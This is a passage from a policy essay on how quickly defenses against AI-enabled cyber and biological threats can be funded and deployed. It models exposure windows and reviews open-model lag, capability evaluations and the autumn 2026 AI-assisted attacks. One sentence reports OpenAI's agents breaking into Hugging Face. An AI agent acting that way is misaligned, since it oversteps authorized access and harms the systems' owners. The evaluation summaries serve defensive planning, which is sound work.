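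A levy would also be slower to set up. OpenAI started a billion-dollar program without needing legislation, while a levy has to get through a legislature despite the companies' lobbying. Once passed, it would bring in money every year, even when the companies aren't under pressure from a scandal to give. Credits and grants therefore make the most sense for work that can be finished soon, such as a code review or a trial. Wages, sequencing supplies and replacement equipment need a funder that will still be paying in ten years.

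| Defense | Who could pay for tools and proof | Who could pay to install and run it | Who may still go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sequencing | Foundations; public laboratories with company credits | National governments, from taxes or an AI levy | Poor countries without a steady donor |
| Clean indoor air | Foundations; lamp makers with a purchase commitment | Employers for offices; other owners under building codes | Homes, and older buildings that nobody renovates |
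| Software repair | AI companies; large software users | Manufacturers under the EU law; a levy for open-source maintainers | Owners of old devices; libraries with no maintainer |
| Hardened utilities | AI companies, for code review and training | Customers through their bills; grants or a levy for small systems | Utilities with no staff to apply for help |

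## What happens to the scenarios if defenses come late

Somebody may agree to pay for a defense and still get it too late. Whether that happens depends on three lengths of time, counted from the month in which an AI model first demonstrates a dangerous capability. The capability becomes widely available after D months. Work on the matching defense starts after s months and takes a further L months to reach useful coverage. The exposure window, during which the capability is widely available and the defense isn't yet in place, lasts

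s + L − D

months, or zero if that is negative. If D is 8, a defense that starts after 3 months and takes 12 leaves people exposed for 7 months.

Slow installation makes L longer, and a lack of proof that the defense works makes s longer because sensible buyers wait for a trial. If nobody has an incentive to pay, s has no upper limit. Free riding can also stop coverage partway and leave the window open, however early the work began, because owners who don't gain enough privately won't buy the defense.

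### How soon anyone can have the capability

Most estimates of D compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. For the newest estimate, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind by December 3. The leading American open model was about six months behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

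These figures may be too low, because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that another leading open model was about 8 months behind.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 6 to 7 months and warned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

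Average scores can understate what a persistent attacker could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best closed models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so real ones are often harder to attack.

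In biology, knowledge seems to spread about as fast. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the open model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting. It's much less clear what people can do with models that score this well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that a leading model answered 43.8 percent of specialized virology questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise, but it describes mixed evidence on whether models help people with real laboratory tasks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still describes physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

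The open-weight lag is therefore only a stand-in for D. A criminal with stolen access to a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, while someone who has to learn laboratory work may need years after the open model appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the lag in release dates, the time an attacker needs to find a substitute model, and the time until a working attack. It also points out that nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access to a model into installed protection, a period that makes up most of L.

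### Three windows

For software, L can be estimated from patching figures. If a patch takes two weeks to write and half of the remaining machines install it every three months, it reaches 90 percent of machines after about ten months. A utility upgrade might take three years and a national air retrofit ten. The table uses a D of 8 months, which is toward the long end of the estimates and so favors the defenders. It also uses a 2 percent chance per year of a serious attack that the defense would have stopped. The chance of at least one such attack over a window of w years is 1 − 0.98ʷ. All of these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

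| Defense | L | Window if work starts at once | Chance of an attack | Window if work starts a year late | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix | 10 months | 2 months | 0.3% | 14 months | 2% |
| Utility upgrade | 3 years | 2.3 years | 5% | 3.3 years | 7% |
| National air retrofit | 10 years | 9.3 years | 17% | 10.3 years | 19% |

If D were 3 months instead of 8, the software window would grow from 2 months to 7, but the air window would grow by less than 5 percent. The dispute over how far open models trail therefore matters much more for software than for buildings.

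The 17 percent is probably too high in one respect, because it was calculated as if a retrofit gave no protection until the last lamp was installed. If coverage rises steadily over the ten years and the risk falls in proportion, the chance of an attack that gets through is about 8 percent. But the risk wouldn't fall quite in proportion, because the first tenth of the lamps would slow a pandemic without preventing it.

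The estimate is probably too low in another respect, because it assumes the retrofit starts immediately. Toner thought in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun. About 20 months later, no country has started a national air retrofit. Adding those months lengthens the window to 11 years and raises the chance of an attack to 20 percent.

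Negligence explains only part of that delay. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. A government could shorten the wait without spending $214 billion on unproven lamps. It could run the trial now, and write the building code and line up suppliers during the trial.

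### A head start that ran out

This arithmetic has already had a real test in software. In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model with similar hacking ability. In the months between, the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic.

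The head start was long enough to find the flaws but too short to fix most of the ones in open-source code, which were still unpatched in November. Z.ai lengthened D a little, by about the time it takes to patch one serious flaw. It said it would hold the weights back for two weeks for safety checks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

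Firefox's developers fix flaws quickly, but Mozilla published one repair before sending it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out an attack from that repair for about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla could shorten the delay without public money by publishing and shipping repairs at the same time.

### Would abundant AI close the window?

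Buterin answers worries about timing by arguing that a world with very powerful AI would build its defenses much faster than today's world could. The best support for this comes from software. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organizations use their own AI agents to find flaws in the programs they run and patch them without waiting for the vendor, which would bypass the maintainers' backlog. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

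AI could also reduce free riding by making equipment cheaper. If automated factories halved the $1,000 yearly cost of an air cleaner, a restaurant owner who values it at $600 would buy it out of self-interest, and strangers would benefit too. Halving the cost of untargeted sewage sequencing would do little to get cities to buy it, because a city gets almost none of the benefit of finding an unknown virus.

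How far AI shortens L depends on how much of the work it can do. If it speeds up a share a of the work k-fold, then

new L = L × (1 − a + a/k).

Suppose a quarter of the three-year utility upgrade is spent surveying the network, designing the new system, and writing and testing code. If AI does this work ten times faster, the upgrade takes 28 months instead of 36, and even if AI does it instantly, the upgrade still takes 27 months.

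The other 27 months go to approvals, budgets, installation and consent. A town council may set its budget only once a year. Somebody has to stop the old pump before connecting the new controller. Even ordinary software fixes often require testing and downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A trial of germicidal lamps needs at least one winter of infections. Parents can object to lamps over their children's desks, and an AI that patiently answers their questions may not persuade them.

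Cheap AI can add to the human work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) observes that users of open models pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking instead of access. If a cheaper model reports more false flaws, sorting the results may use up the money saved on the search.

None of these delays is inevitable. The first Covid-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, partly because the US government paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. This is good evidence that governments can approve and fund things quickly once people are dying, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a defense that has to be in place beforehand. Robots may eventually install lamps, but school districts would still have to order them.

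Attackers also get the cheap labor, and they don't need a council vote to use it. A critic of open releases told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. By AISI's figures, D has been shrinking for hacking, so a shorter L may only keep the window from growing. The reply is convincing for finding flaws and designing equipment, plausible for manufacturing, and weak for defenses that depend on many owners agreeing to spend money.

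### Where the story goes from there

If defenses come late, a scenario can still end in more than one way. In the mildest case, hospitals cancel operations and companies pay ransoms for a few bad years, but by the end most organizations have installed the defenses they needed, much as they did after the worms of the early internet. This requires that people can survive the attacks and learn from them, and that the victims are the ones able to fix the problem, so it fits software and, to a lesser extent, utilities.

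Catching up is harder if new capabilities keep arriving. If D is 8 months and a software fix takes 10, each window of exposure lasts two months. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months, people are exposed a third of the time. If D falls to 4 months, each window lasts six months and a new one opens just as the last one closes, so people are always exposed, even though defenders may be working faster than ever.

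In a harsher version, a limited disaster leads to funding. An engineered flu kills 50,000 people, and legislatures that had ignored clean air and sequencing vote to fund both within weeks. Work can then start sooner, but installation still takes just as long. Voters would have to stay interested for most of a decade, and the money would have to go to defenses that work against the next pathogen as well as the last one, unlike much of the spending after the anthrax letters. The disaster also has to be large enough to make a legislature act but small enough to leave the factories running. Even after Covid-19 killed millions of people, Congress didn't pass the $65 billion plan. This scenario matters most for sequencing and for clean air in public places, which have the fewest private buyers, but relying on it seems unwise.

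Protection could also go to the rich and leave everyone else exposed. That requires defenses that owners can keep others from using, such as filtered offices, private security teams and backup power. These protect the rich tolerably against hackers and blackouts, but less well against a contagious disease, because wealthy people still meet others outside their filtered buildings and the outbreak keeps growing among the unprotected. The arrangement can also sustain itself. People who have bought their own protection have less reason to vote for shared protection, and attackers who find one hospital well defended can try a poorer one. The best hope is that early buyers bring prices down for everyone else, which may happen with lamps but is unlikely with security staff.

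Governments might instead turn to restricting models or watching people. In the formula, a restriction lengthens D. An extra year would close the two-month software window but would only cut the air window from 112 months to 100. A temporary delay therefore suits defenses that are already moving quickly, and it's compatible with a scenario in which AI spreads. To cover a ten-year retrofit, governments would have to hold a capability back for about ten years while it kept getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

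If governments restrict open models, the scenario no longer involves widely available AI, even if nobody dies. Restrictions also require cooperation between the United States and China, since the best open models are Chinese, and they can't recall models that people have already downloaded. For now, the US government is not moving toward restrictions. It considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and its voluntary reviews of new models reportedly exclude open ones. A bad attack could change this quickly, but such controls don't always last. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on resilience describes how the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, before the courts and the executive branch rolled back the rules. The temptation to restrict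 models would be strongest in biology, because its defenses are the slowest. Screening synthetic DNA orders is a milder step that would not restrict the models.

In the last branch, a catastrophe happens before defenses catch up. This requires an attacker who wants mass death, a model that makes up for missing expertise, success in the laboratory, and a pathogen that spreads faster than people can respond. Each of these is uncertain, but they need to coincide only once. If one serious biological attack in ten became a catastrophe, the 17 percent chance of an attack would imply a 1.7 percent chance of catastrophe. That is small next to the chance of a costly interval, yet it could easily account for most of the expected deaths. This branch mainly concerns clean air, sequencing and medical countermeasures, though a long blackout over a large region could also kill many people.

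### The attacks of autumn 2026

Some of this has begun to happen with software. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington slowed preparations while the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The center said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

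Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

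The British finding is the most useful one here because it distinguishes a lack of working defenses from a failure to deploy them. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, then working defenses existed and the victims hadn't put them in place. In these cases, the premise about deployment failed. The finding doesn't show that free riding was the reason. Whoever makes backups and installs updates promptly gets most of the benefit, so many of the victims were probably short of staff or had taken the chance that they wouldn't be attacked.

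The dates fit the idea that a window opened when GLM-5.3 came out in August, but they don't prove it. Resold access to closed models would have helped attackers even without an open model. Breach counts are also a rough measure, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Neither the British nor the Japanese figures measure damage. So far the autumn looks more like the start of a damaging interval than a catastrophe.

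Real cyberattacks are weak evidence about biological defenses. A hacker can try a thousand targets in a night, see at once what worked, and get paid for it. Someone making a pathogen needs materials, a laboratory and weeks of skilled work for each attempt, and has no comparable way to earn money from it. The defenses also differ, since a company can install an overdue software update this week but can't refit its building that fast. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, and the same caution applies to evidence from real attacks.

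The lack of a biological attack that autumn is no reason for comfort either. Three months without an attack would be 99.5 percent likely if the yearly probability were 2 percent, and still 97 percent likely if it were 10 percent.

### Writing deployment into a scenario

A scenario in which "by 2030, cities have installed germicidal lamps" leaves out the step most likely to fail. A writer can include that step by stating who pays, when the work starts, how much it covers each year, and what a reader could check along the way. The entries below are invented to show the format.

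| Defense | Payer | Start | Coverage at the end of 2028 | Coverage at the end of 2030 | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted sequencing | CDC, from a regular budget | October 2027 | 10% of people | 30% of people | The spending law; days from sample to warning |
| Clean indoor air | Employers; federal grants for schools and stations | January 2028 | 10% of transmission | 30% of transmission | Trial results; sales of lamps and filters |
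| Open-source repair | AI companies | January 2027 | 50% of reported flaws | 80% of reported flaws | Public counts of patches; time to reach 90% of machines |
| Small water utilities | A levy on AI companies | October 2028 | None | 25% of systems | Whether the levy passes; inspection results |

The coverage figures can then determine what happens in the plot. In *AI 2027* the pathogens are released in mid-2030, when clean air would cover a quarter of transmission on the schedule above. If rapid testing and Buterin's boost to immunity were equally far along, the three measures together would lower the reproduction number of a virus like the original Covid-19 from 3 to about 1.9, so the outbreak would keep growing. For it to shrink, coverage would have to be slightly more than half. That would require the program to start in 2025, or the installers to finish the whole country in under five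 years instead of ten. A writer can reasonably choose either, as long as readers can see the choice and judge it.

A scenario should apply the same speed of AI progress to attackers and defenders. Buterin accused *AI 2027* of favoring the attacker, but a hopeful scenario can make the opposite mistake if robots wire a million classrooms in a year while the people planning attacks still work at the pace of 2026. Rerunning the scenario with L doubled also helps show how much the ending depends on how quickly people install defenses. If the ending changes, the writer should say which branch follows.

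Each indicator also needs a date. The coverage figures in the clean-air row depend on a large trial succeeding before January 2028. If none has reported success by then, the figures for every later year are too high, and readers will know this long before 2030.
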